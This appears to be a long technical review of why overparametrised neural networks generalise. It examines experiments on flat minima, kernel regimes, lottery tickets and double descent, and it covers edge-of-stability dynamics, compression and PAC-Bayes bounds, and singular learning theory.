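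| Flat minima | Batches of 32 and 1,024, CIFAR-10 | Largest Hessian eigenvalue 0.19 and 2.24 | 85.78 and 84.17 |
| Kernel regime | Widths of 32 and 4,096, MNIST | Relative weight movement 0.94 and 0.08 | 91.6 and 93.9 |
| Winning tickets | 10% of weights, with original and new starting values, CIFAR-10 | Full network's test accuracy 84.87% | 83.72 and 80.92 |
| Double descent | 72,990 and 4,150,890 parameters, CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy 39.8% and 99.9% | 32.9 and 72.0 |

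Johannsen concludes that generalisation comes from several mechanisms working together. The individual results mostly agree with earlier work, but several are weaker evidence than they first appear.

The batch-size comparison varies the number of steps and the learning rate as well as the noise in the gradients. Over 80 epochs, batches of 32 give about 125,000 steps and batches of 2,048 only about 2,000. Johannsen describes the learning rate as proportional to batch size, which would give 0.0025 for the smaller batches and 0.16 for the larger, but the listed rates are 0.005 and 0.10. The gap of 2.25 points could therefore come from any of these three differences or some combination. Adam with batches of 128 reached 85.47 per cent, about the same as SGD with the smallest batches.

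Johannsen also cites a full-batch run that reached 32.71 per cent test accuracy as evidence that noise is critical, but the run took too few small steps to show this. It used a subset of 5,000 images and made one step per epoch, or about 80 in all, at a learning rate of 0.001, and its training accuracy reached only 36.7 per cent. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch networks matched SGD.

The sharpness result compares only two networks, so it can't show whether sharpness predicts test error among networks trained in the same way. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 raised the training loss by 158 per cent in the flatter network and 1,932 per cent in the sharper one, but these percentages also depend on how small each loss was to begin with.

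In the width experiment, a 128-fold increase in width reduced relative weight movement by a factor of 11.3, the square root of 128. Kernel theory predicts this rate, but small relative movement does not prove that the features stayed fixed. For example, a typical random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that stretches inputs by at most a factor of about 2 has a Frobenius norm of 64. Adding a rank-one matrix of norm 2 changes the weights by only 3 per cent, but for one input direction, it can change the output by as much as the original matrix stretches any input. A better test would compare each network's predictions with those of its own kernel.

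The evidence for double descent is the weakest. On MNIST, test accuracy rose almost steadily with size, from 89.7 to 96.9 per cent, so there was no peak in test error. On CIFAR-10, test error did peak, but at a network that reached only 45.8 per cent training accuracy and so was far from fitting the data. Its test accuracy varied by 17.5 points (one standard deviation) between random starts, which suggests that some runs failed to train. The networks that could fit the data did improve with size, from 65.8 to 72.0 per cent. The network that scored 65.8 per cent here has the same architecture as the one that scored about 85 per cent in the batch-size comparison. Johannsen doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the effects of batch size and pruning combined.

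The pruning result is more convincing. With only 5 per cent of its weights left, the network reached 81.48 per cent accuracy when trained from its original starting values, slightly better than with 10 per cent of its weights and new starting values. But this pruned network, like other "lottery tickets", was found by training the full network first.

### A design that would reveal interactions

Even without these problems, Johannsen's experiments could not show how the mechanisms interact, because they test each one on a separate series of networks, except for batch size and sharpness, which share a series. Johannsen acknowledges that flatness and good generalisation could both result from a third factor.

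A factorial design would switch each mechanism on and off in every combination. With four mechanisms there are 16 combinations, for example from these options:

| Mechanism | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of SGD | Full-batch training, continued until it fits the data | Small batches |
| Flatness | Ordinary loss | Added penalty on a sharpness measure that ignores rescaling |
| Feature learning | Large output multiplier | Small output multiplier |
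| Sparsity | All weights | Fixed mask, with equal total training time |

Suppose small batches beat full batches by 2 points with the ordinary loss. If they help only by leading to flatter minima, adding a sharpness penalty should give full-batch training much the same benefit, and the lead should shrink towards zero. If the two mechanisms are independent, the lead should stay near 2 points. With five random starts for each combination of batch size and loss, and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about what Johannsen found for batch size, the change in the lead (the interaction) would have a standard error of about 0.27 points, so an interaction of 2 points would be easy to detect.

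Geiping and colleagues' gradient penalty helped full-batch training but not SGD, which is a small example of such an interaction. Han and colleagues tested neural collapse and flatness, but with separate interventions. They argue that collapse is just one way to reach flatness, and a combined experiment could test this by suppressing collapse while holding flatness constant.

Jiang and colleagues' 2,187 networks form a complete factorial design over training settings such as depth and dropout. They measured sharpness and weight norms afterwards as outcomes, rather than controlling them directly. Dziugaite and colleagues likewise did not intervene on the dynamics of SGD, and suggested that doing so could separate out the role of implicit bias.

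The main difficulty is changing one mechanism without disturbing the others. A sharpness penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, and a large output multiplier can stop a network from fitting its training data, as happened with the linearised networks on CIFAR-10. The experimenter would need to tune the learning rate separately for each combination and train every network to the same loss. That probably means starting with tasks small enough that networks can fit the training data under all 16 combinations.

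## Results that connect two or more of the explanations

In a few simple models, we can calculate how two mechanisms interact, rather than trying to separate them by experiment. The clearest example is a linear model in which the same training algorithm can produce either the kernel solution or a sparse one.

### The diagonal linear network

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear model whose coefficients have the form u² − v², where u and v are the trained weights. With two inputs, it predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂². This diagonal linear network can compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent can lead to a different one. All the weights start at the same positive value α, so the prediction starts at zero.

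The gradient for each weight contains that weight as a factor, so weights grow or shrink exponentially. With very small steps and one training example, the coefficients end at

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and ν is whatever number makes the model fit the example. For the input (1, 2) and target 5 used throughout, this gives:

| Starting size α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
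|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 5.01 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 5.89 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 6.21 | 2.51 |

When α is large, a small relative change in the weights is enough to fit the example, so ν is small and sinh(νxᵢ) is almost equal to νxᵢ. The coefficients are then nearly proportional to the inputs, as in ordinary regression started from zero. When α is small, the weights have to grow many times over, and those attached to the larger input grow so much faster that they account for nearly all of the output. As α decreases, the solution moves from (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares, towards (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values.

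Woodworth and colleagues prove this for any number of examples and inputs, provided that training reaches zero error. The solution minimises a known function of the coefficients that depends on α. When α is large, training is lazy, with a fixed kernel, and the function behaves like the sum of squares. When α is small, training is rich and the function behaves like the sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. The same formula covers intermediate values of α.

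The theorem identifies the solution, but the solution's test error depends on the true rule. Starting from large weights gives the right solution if the rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂, starting from small weights gives nearly the right one if it is y = 2.5x₂, and both give the wrong one if it is y = 5x₁. The difference can be very large when only a few of many inputs matter. If r of d inputs matter, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs on the order of r log d examples, while the one with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d. For five relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants.

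Getting close to the sparse solution can require an exponentially small α, and training is slow near zero because the gradient almost vanishes there. With three or more layers, α doesn't have to be nearly as small. Woodworth and colleagues found similar effects of scale in nonlinear networks, where standard starting weights were close to the boundary between the two regimes, but they have no formula for the solution those networks reach.

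### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can settle only at minima that are flat enough for its learning rate. On the loss ½Sx², which has sharpness S, each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. For η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. At S = 19 the factor is −0.9 and the oscillation shrinks toward zero, but at S = 21 it is −1.1 and the oscillation becomes 117 times larger in 50 steps.

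In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate η of 0.01. The sharpness rose to the threshold of 2/η, which is 200 here, at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss went up, but training did not diverge. The sharpness fell back below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the cycle began again. This regime, in which sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss falls over the long run, is called the edge of stability.

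The oscillation itself lowers the sharpness. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from the centre of the oscillation, along the most sharply curved direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where L is the loss, S is the sharpness, and the gradients ∇L and ∇S are those at the centre. The middle term changes sign when x does, so it cancels out over successive steps. The last term contains x² and does not cancel, so each step also moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the sharpness. The larger the oscillation, the stronger this effect, which is why the process is self-stabilising.

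Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillation to get a smooth path that they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the average of x². It is zero when the sharpness is below the threshold, 2/η. At the threshold, if the loss gradient would otherwise push the sharpness up, σ² takes the one value that holds the sharpness at 2/η. For example, if −∇L is (3, 4) and ∇S is (0, 2), then σ² must be 4 for the sharpness penalty to cancel the second component, and the weights move in the direction (3, 0). When several eigenvalues reach the threshold together, a matrix replaces σ².

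The derivation is heuristic, and it assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. But the central flow accurately predicts the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve for several architectures. It is less accurate at very high learning rates and, in some cases, with the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives the central flow and a competing description from a single function of two successive weight settings, and extends both to momentum and Adam.

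The edge of stability strongly links the training algorithm to the geometry of the loss, but not to test error. Cohen and colleagues deliberately left generalisation aside because the best test accuracy usually requires small batches. With small batches, gradient noise typically keeps the sharpness below 2/η, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the field's empirical laws.

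The rescaling objection showed that sharpness can change without changing the function. In the model abx with loss ½(ab − 1)², a learning rate of 0.05 puts the sharpness threshold for stability at 40, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at the much sharper minimum (10, 0.1). Both minima give the same function, so the learning rate affects the weights but not the test error. Linking stability to test error therefore requires a theorem about which functions stable minima can represent.

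### What stable minima can compute

For networks with one input, there is such a theorem. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, consider a two-layer ReLU network of any width, trained on noisy labels with squared-error loss. The network computes a line with kinks. They show that if the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + R√(2L),

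where L is the training loss and the inputs lie between −R and R, with R at least 1. The integral adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, each weighted by g, which is large in the middle of the data and shrinks to zero at the edges. At zero loss, a learning rate of 0.1 allows a weighted total of 9.5, and a rate of 0.4 allows only 2.

Fitting noise requires a much larger total change of slope than this. If n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels have noise of standard deviation σ, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart and differ in height by about σ. A line through all of them has slopes of about σn and changes direction at nearly every point, so its total change of slope is about σn². Gradient descent can therefore settle on an exact fit only if the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, however wide the network is. With ten times as much data, this limit is 100 times smaller.

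The theorem leads to bounds on test error. Away from the edges of the data, the generalisation gap of a stable network trained on n examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^0.4, ignoring logarithms. If the network's training error is also no higher than the true function's, its squared distance from the true function falls as 1/n^0.8 for a standard class of functions, compared with 1/n^0.67 at best for kernel methods. Ten times as much data then cuts the squared distance by a factor of 6.3 instead of 4.6. In simulations, higher learning rates also gave functions with fewer kinks, which is a form of sparsity.

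Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds a stable network that fits well. A learning rate that is too high excludes the true function as well as the noise. Their result covers only networks that do not interpolate, so it can't explain why networks generalise after fitting noisy labels exactly.

In higher dimensions the guarantee becomes much weaker. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. The generalisation gap of stable networks still goes to zero as n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and more than 10^15 times as much in 100. For solutions with small weights, such as those found with weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as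 1/n^0.25 in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve this bound.

The guarantee weakens because a high-dimensional ball has many directions in which a hidden unit can respond to only a few points near the surface. Such a unit can have large weights and fit noise with little effect on the average curvature. The researchers observed this when they trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear rule with 10 inputs. A learning rate of 0.9 produced a stable network that fitted the noise. Each unit was active on at most about 10 per cent of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. Weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01 also produced a stable network, but its weights were small and it avoided fitting the noise, with an error of 0.055.

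Real data rarely fill a ball evenly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) that if the inputs lie in a limited number of m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For m = 5, halving this bound still takes about 16,000 times as much data. For inputs on the surface of a sphere, they construct stable networks that fit every training example exactly, so stability cannot rule out memorisation. The same learning rate can therefore limit overfitting strongly or not at all, depending on the shape of the data.

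### The flattest fits and hidden directions

Stability only requires the sharpness to be below a threshold. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) instead studies the flattest exact fits, measured by the trace of the Hessian. The inputs are Gaussian and the labels depend on only a few hidden directions, as in the examples where feature learning beats kernels. There are as many examples as input dimensions and at least as many hidden units as examples.

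Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a bad solution flatter, but only up to a point. If the hidden units are poorly aligned with the directions that determine the labels, the trace, which measures sharpness, stays at least about √n times its minimum under any rescaling, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 training examples, that is a factor of about 100. When the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, and the noise and approximation error are low enough, every fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has low test error.

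This theorem connects flatness to both learned features and test error. The counterexamples of Wen and colleagues and of Schliserman and colleagues do not contradict it, because both depend on inputs that take only two values. With Gaussian inputs, Vardhan and colleagues can extend their result even to networks with biases, which caused the problem in Wen and colleagues' counterexample. No one has yet proved that ordinary training finds one of the flattest fits. Gradient descent at the edge of stability only keeps the sharpness near 2/η, which may be far above the minimum.

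### Grokking as a late change of regime

The results so far assume a fixed training regime, but a network can start in the lazy regime and move to the rich one later. This may explain why test accuracy improves so late in grokking. In the original experiments, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that such a network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They reproduced the delay in a two-layer network without weight decay.

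The diagonal network shows how this can happen with weight decay. The loss gradient makes uᵢ grow and vᵢ shrink at the same relative rate, so it leaves their product unchanged. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, weight decay shrinks the product as e^(−2λt). At time t, the coefficients are therefore almost the same as if training had started from αe^(−λt) without weight decay, so the effect of the large starting weights gradually fades.

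With α = 10, λ = 0.01 and time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the network fits the example to within 1 per cent by time 0.0012, when its coefficients are close to (1, 2). The effective starting size falls to 1 at time 230, 0.1 at time 461 and 0.01 at time 691. The table above gives predictions for the new input (1, 0) of 0.925, 0.155 and 0.016 at those times. If the true rule is y = 2.5x₂, the correct answer is 0, so the test prediction improves hundreds of thousands of times later than the training prediction.

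If the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂, the prediction is correct at the start, and the same move into the rich regime makes it wrong. Entering the rich regime improves generalisation only when the rich solution suits the data. The same condition applies to the diagonal network without weight decay.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) studies a much broader class of networks trained with weight decay. It bounds test error by a sum of three terms, which depend on how well the training data cover the input space, how well the network fits those data, and how much the network's output varies between training points. Delayed generalisation can occur when the second term becomes small before the third does. This requires training to stay near the best fits for long enough, and the network to approximately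 satisfy a scaling condition like the one for homogeneous networks. The theorem is about test error, but it gives only an upper bound, and a late fall in that bound doesn't prove that the error itself was high until then.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used a method from statistical physics to analyse wide two-layer networks with many examples per input dimension. They found that if the starting function is simple enough, the network learns useful features quickly and fits noise much more slowly. Test error therefore falls, then rises again as the network partly unlearns its features. Their calculation covers test error, but it relies on a physics approximation rather than a complete proof.

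On this account, a network can generalise because training stops between the two time scales, even if the solution it would eventually reach is poor. This differs from explanations based on a property of the final solution, such as having the smallest norm or the largest margin. It also needs a different test, which is to continue training well past the usual stopping point and see whether test error rises.

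### Flat solutions and sparse solutions

Flatness can also lead to sparsity. For deep linear networks, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a proof that minimising the trace of the Hessian favours low-rank solutions. We can check by hand that it similarly favours sparse solutions in the diagonal network.

With the loss ½(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ − 5)² and the input (1, 2), the Hessian at an exact fit has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²). For given coefficients, this is smallest when one weight in each pair is zero, and it then equals 4|β₁| + 16|β₂|. The sharpness is therefore a weighted sum of absolute values:

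| Exact fit | Lowest possible sharpness |
|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 20 |
| (1, 2) | 36 |
| (0, 2.5) | 40 |

The flattest fit is sparse, but it is the opposite of the sparse fit that small starting weights give. With a learning rate of 0.06, the stability threshold is 33.3, so gradient descent could not settle at (1, 2) or (0, 2.5). The conflict arises because the second input is larger, which makes the output more sensitive to that input's weights. If both inputs had the same average square over a larger training set, the flattest fit (by the trace) would be the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, and flatness and small starting weights would favour the same fit. Whether they do can therefore depend on the scale of the inputs.

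### Tickets and linearly connected minima

In practical networks, the main evidence linking geometry to sparsity comes from lottery tickets. To study linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights, with the batches in a different order for each copy. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final weight settings. If the error doesn't rise noticeably, the two minima are linearly connected.

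Sparse subnetworks found by magnitude pruning matched the full network's accuracy only when two copies trained with different batch orders ended in linearly connected minima. For larger networks, this required rewinding. The result concerns test accuracy directly, but it is a correlation, and a third factor could make a subnetwork both accurate and insensitive to batch order. Maene and colleagues found that a less order-sensitive training method makes rewinding unnecessary, which suggests that sensitivity to batch order is at least part of the reason some subnetworks fall short of the full network's accuracy.

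Linear connection is also a property of the weights, so two networks that compute the same function may not be linearly connected. In the model abx, the minima (a, b) = (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) compute the same function. Halfway between them, at (2.5, 0.625), the product ab is 1.56 and the loss rises to 0.16, so there is a barrier between them. A barrier between two copies of a ticket therefore doesn't show that they learned different rules.

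Connected minima help to explain why pruning works. If the order of the batches no longer affects which region training ends in, a retrained ticket can return to the region the full network reached, which fits the evidence that tickets relearn almost the same function.

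## Unifying by simplicity: compression bounds and singular learning theory

The results in simple models each connect a few explanations under particular assumptions, but Wilson proposes one principle for the whole effect. He argues that a model can be as flexible as we like if it is biased towards simple functions among those that fit the data. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction that rules functions out. It can come from the implicit bias of the training algorithm, the architecture, a regulariser or a Bayesian prior.

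The principle would explain three effects. Extra parameters do no harm because the model uses them only when a simpler function can't fit the data. In benign overfitting, the model captures the pattern with a simple function and adds complexity only where it is needed to fit noisy labels. Double descent occurs because, once a model can fit all the training data, many solutions have the same loss, and the preference for simplicity determines which one training finds. Wilson argues that this preference gets stronger as models grow.

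### A polynomial and a Gaussian process

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150. Its training loss includes the penalty Σ 2^j wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j, so the penalty for a coefficient of a given size is 1,024 times as large on x¹⁰ as on the constant term. The polynomial describes a smooth curve reasonably well when the data follow one, but it also bends enough to pass through every point when the data are pure noise.

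In a second test, Wilson drew between 10 and 100 training points from three functions of varying complexity. A 15th-degree polynomial with a milder penalty of this kind predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial for every function and training-set size.

A Gaussian process replaces the list of weights with a probability distribution over functions. The one Wilson uses makes gradually changing functions more likely, but it can still fit any labels on distinct inputs. When it was fitted to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, it had no training error, and its test error rose steadily with the share of altered labels, as in the random-label experiment. Wilson also reports the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives the training labels before it is fitted to them. The marginal likelihood fell as more labels were altered, for both the Gaussian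 process and a ResNet, so it can distinguish real labels from random ones.

These examples show that models other than neural networks can fit noise exactly. But in both, someone chose the bias towards simple functions by hand. An ordinary network has no explicit penalty on complicated functions, so we need a way to measure whether it is biased towards simple ones.

One measure is the effective dimension, the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + α) over the eigenvalues hᵢ of the Hessian, where α is a constant. An eigenvalue much larger than α adds about 1 to the sum and a much smaller one adds about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In the two-weight model, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so the effective dimension is 0.98 when α = 0.1. Wilson shows that the effective dimension of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 rises with width until the network can fit its training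 data, then falls along with the test loss.

Effective dimension is a form of flatness, and Wilson accepts that rescaling the layers can change it. In the model abx with α = 1, the effective dimension is 0.67 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. In his main argument, Wilson instead measures the function's simplicity by the length of its description.

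### The countable-hypothesis bound

Before seeing the data, we give each function h that the model could compute a prior probability P(h). The countable-hypothesis bound then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, that every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof starts with a single function fixed in advance. The probability that its test error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). We give each function its own margin t, set so that this bound equals δP(h). The probability that any function exceeds its margin is then at most the sum of these terms, which is δ, so the guarantee covers whichever function training selects. Functions with a high prior probability get small margins, and the number of functions doesn't matter. A poorly chosen prior loosens the bound, but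 the bound still holds.

Wilson bases the prior on description length. If a file of k bits is enough to specify h, we can give h a prior probability of about 2^(−k), and ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69k. The smallest possible k is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this in general, but the size of any file that reproduces h is an upper limit, which is enough for the bound.

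With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and 95 per cent confidence, the expression under the square root for a function stored in 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, is (5,545 + 3)/100,000, so the generalisation gap is at most about 24 percentage points. For a function stored in 8 million bits, the formula gives 745 points, which guarantees nothing. If a network classifies all its training data correctly, the bound guarantees that it will do better than guessing among ten classes only if it can be stored in about 117,000 bits or fewer. The Inception network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment has 1.65 million weights, or 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight, so we would have to compress it about 450-fold.

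The bound passes the random-label test automatically. Recording 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits, so a function that fits them all almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. At that length, the bound allows a gap of 107 points. A function that fits real labels may have a much shorter description, even though the network can fit either set.

### PAC-Bayes and the image bounds

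If many weight settings predict about equally well, a description that specifies exactly one of them wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a whole distribution Q over functions, which we can choose after seeing the data, while the prior P stays fixed. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give this basic version, in which the errors are averages over functions drawn from Q:

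test error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q differs from the prior P. If Q always picks the same function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is nearly the same as before. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a thousandth of the prior's probability, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however improbable each function in the region is. This makes the old argument about flat minima rigorous, because specifying a large region takes few bits. Zhang and Louis's bound for random exact fits has the same form, with Q as the prior restricted to those fits.

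Lotfi and colleagues worked out the bound for image classifiers using a very compact description:

1. They drew the starting weights and a random set of directions in weight space, independently of the data.
2. They trained the network to move only along those directions, so the result depends on a much shorter list of numbers.
3. They rounded these numbers to a few levels, which they chose during training, and compressed the list.
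4. They put the length of the file and the training error of the rounded network into the bound.

For MNIST, the file was only 0.38 kilobytes. The table shows upper bounds on test error, in per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Dataset | Prior fixed before training | Prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
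| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Wilson cites the bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result and computed the bound from the remaining examples only. They point out that nearly all the learning happens in the first stage, which the bound does not cover. The second stage changed the network so little that the bound was in effect a test on a validation set. In their view, a bound explains learning only if its prior is fixed before any training, and their bound of that kind for CIFAR-10 is 58.2 per cent.

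### What the image bounds explain

The bounds with a fixed prior are loose, but they vary with factors that affect generalisation. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound was 100 per cent. On normal images, a convolutional network compressed better and had a better bound than a fully connected network with the same number of weights (about 500,000). It lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the bound for CIFAR-10 from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent.

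Lotfi and colleagues also compared SGD with full-batch training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error bounds were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent respectively. They conclude that SGD's biases are not needed to understand why networks generalise. However, these bounds are far above the actual error of such networks, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of several points in test accuracy.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis object that a tight bound of this kind does not explain the original network. They separated the bound into the compressed network's training error and a KL term. The training error was large and grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the test error. The KL term hardly changed with the amount of data and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On this evidence, the bound is fairly tight because the compressed network is too limited to overfit much, whereas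 the puzzle concerns networks that fit their training data exactly.

Wilson replies that networks trained in a random subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that newer bounds for language models do not depend on this kind of compression. Another weakness, which Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, is that their bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones usually generalise better.

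### Bounds for language models

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to the loss used in language modelling. They combined random subspaces with LoRA, which stores the change to a weight matrix as a low-rank matrix. Later bounds relied on storing each weight in about 4 bits, so the file still grew in proportion to the number of weights.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, removed this dependence by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A teacher network trains on real text. A student network generates candidate texts from a fixed random seed and trains on a subset selected so that the accepted texts follow the teacher's distribution. The compressed file records only which candidates to accept. Anyone with the file can repeat the process and recover the student exactly, without the teacher.

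Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher and the student to the file's length, so the length depends on what the student has yet to learn rather than on the randomness of the data. Suppose the text is a batch of 1,000 coin tosses. Recording them takes 1,000 bits if the coin is fair. If both networks already expect a fair coin, the student's own random tosses can serve as the text, and the step adds almost no bits. If the teacher has learned that heads comes up 90 per cent of the time and the student still expects 50 per cent, the step adds about 531 bits.

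For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, the file needs close to 1 bit per parameter. If C is the file's length per training token, in natural-log units, and V is the number of possible tokens, the bound on the generalisation gap is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies. At 1 bit per parameter, C is about 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and ignoring Σ, the gap is at most 0.64. At 4 bits per parameter it would be 2.03. For comparison, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8.

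Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed shorter files to reach the smallest model's final loss, even as the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. When models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the file's length per parameter fell as a power of model size, so the bound became tighter as models grew. These results support Wilson's claim that larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity, which the image bounds could not show. Qiu and colleagues note that some of the effect comes from the extra computation a larger model uses to decode its file.

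The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher or to an ordinarily trained model. It is strongest for models that see each token only once, whose training loss is already a good guide to their test loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained for many epochs on 100 million tokens, the complexity term rose faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one epoch. This may be partly because the file can only get longer during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned.

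### Why training finds compressible solutions

A compression bound gives a function the same guarantee whether SGD or a lucky guess produced it. The bound can therefore explain why a compressible solution generalises, but not why training ends at one. A solution can also generalise without being compressible. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier generalises well although its weights store all the training noise, and Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise.

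Wilson replies that simple solutions are much easier to find. He argues that as a network grows, flat and compressible solutions fill an ever larger share of the volume that fits the data, so only an adversarial optimiser would miss them. His evidence includes Chiang and colleagues' experiments with guess and check. But Peleg and Hein traced the close match between guess and check and SGD in those experiments to unusual starting weights, and found that SGD did much better with standard ones. This result is compatible with Wilson's view, since he claims only that the optimiser's bias is unnecessary for "respectable" generalisation. Random choice among exact fits would then explain most of the accuracy, and something else must explain SGD's lead.

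He also calls it an open question why larger networks tend to learn simpler functions. Qiu and colleagues' partial answer is that larger models learn more from each example. A student that learns quickly stays close to its teacher and needs fewer corrections, so the file is shorter. This explains compressibility by fast learning, but not why large networks learn so fast.

### Singular learning theory

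Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a learner that provably favours simple solutions, but this learner is Bayesian and does not use SGD. It starts with a prior over the weights and multiplies the prior density of each weight setting by the probability that the setting assigns to the training data. For n training examples with average loss L, measured as a negative log probability, this multiplier is e^(−nL). The learner then averages predictions over the resulting distribution, the posterior, instead of choosing a single weight setting.

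Classical statistics assumes that different weight settings give different functions. But a neural network can compute the same function after we swap hidden units, rescale layers or change the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. Models with this redundancy are called singular, and models without it are called regular.

The theory measures redundancy by how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. For small ε, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is d/2 in a regular model with d weights, but it can be much smaller in a singular model.

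In a model with two weights, a and b, between −1 and 1, the loss a² + b² is zero only at (0, 0), while the loss (ab)² is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. The second is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the model abx when the correct output is always zero. The first loss is at most ε inside a circle with area πε, and the second is at most ε on a share √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) of the square. The exponent of ε, λ, is therefore 1 for the first model, which is regular, and ½ for the second, which is singular.

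| Largest loss allowed, ε | Share of settings for a² + b² (%) | Share of settings for (ab)² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 5.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079 | 0.79 |

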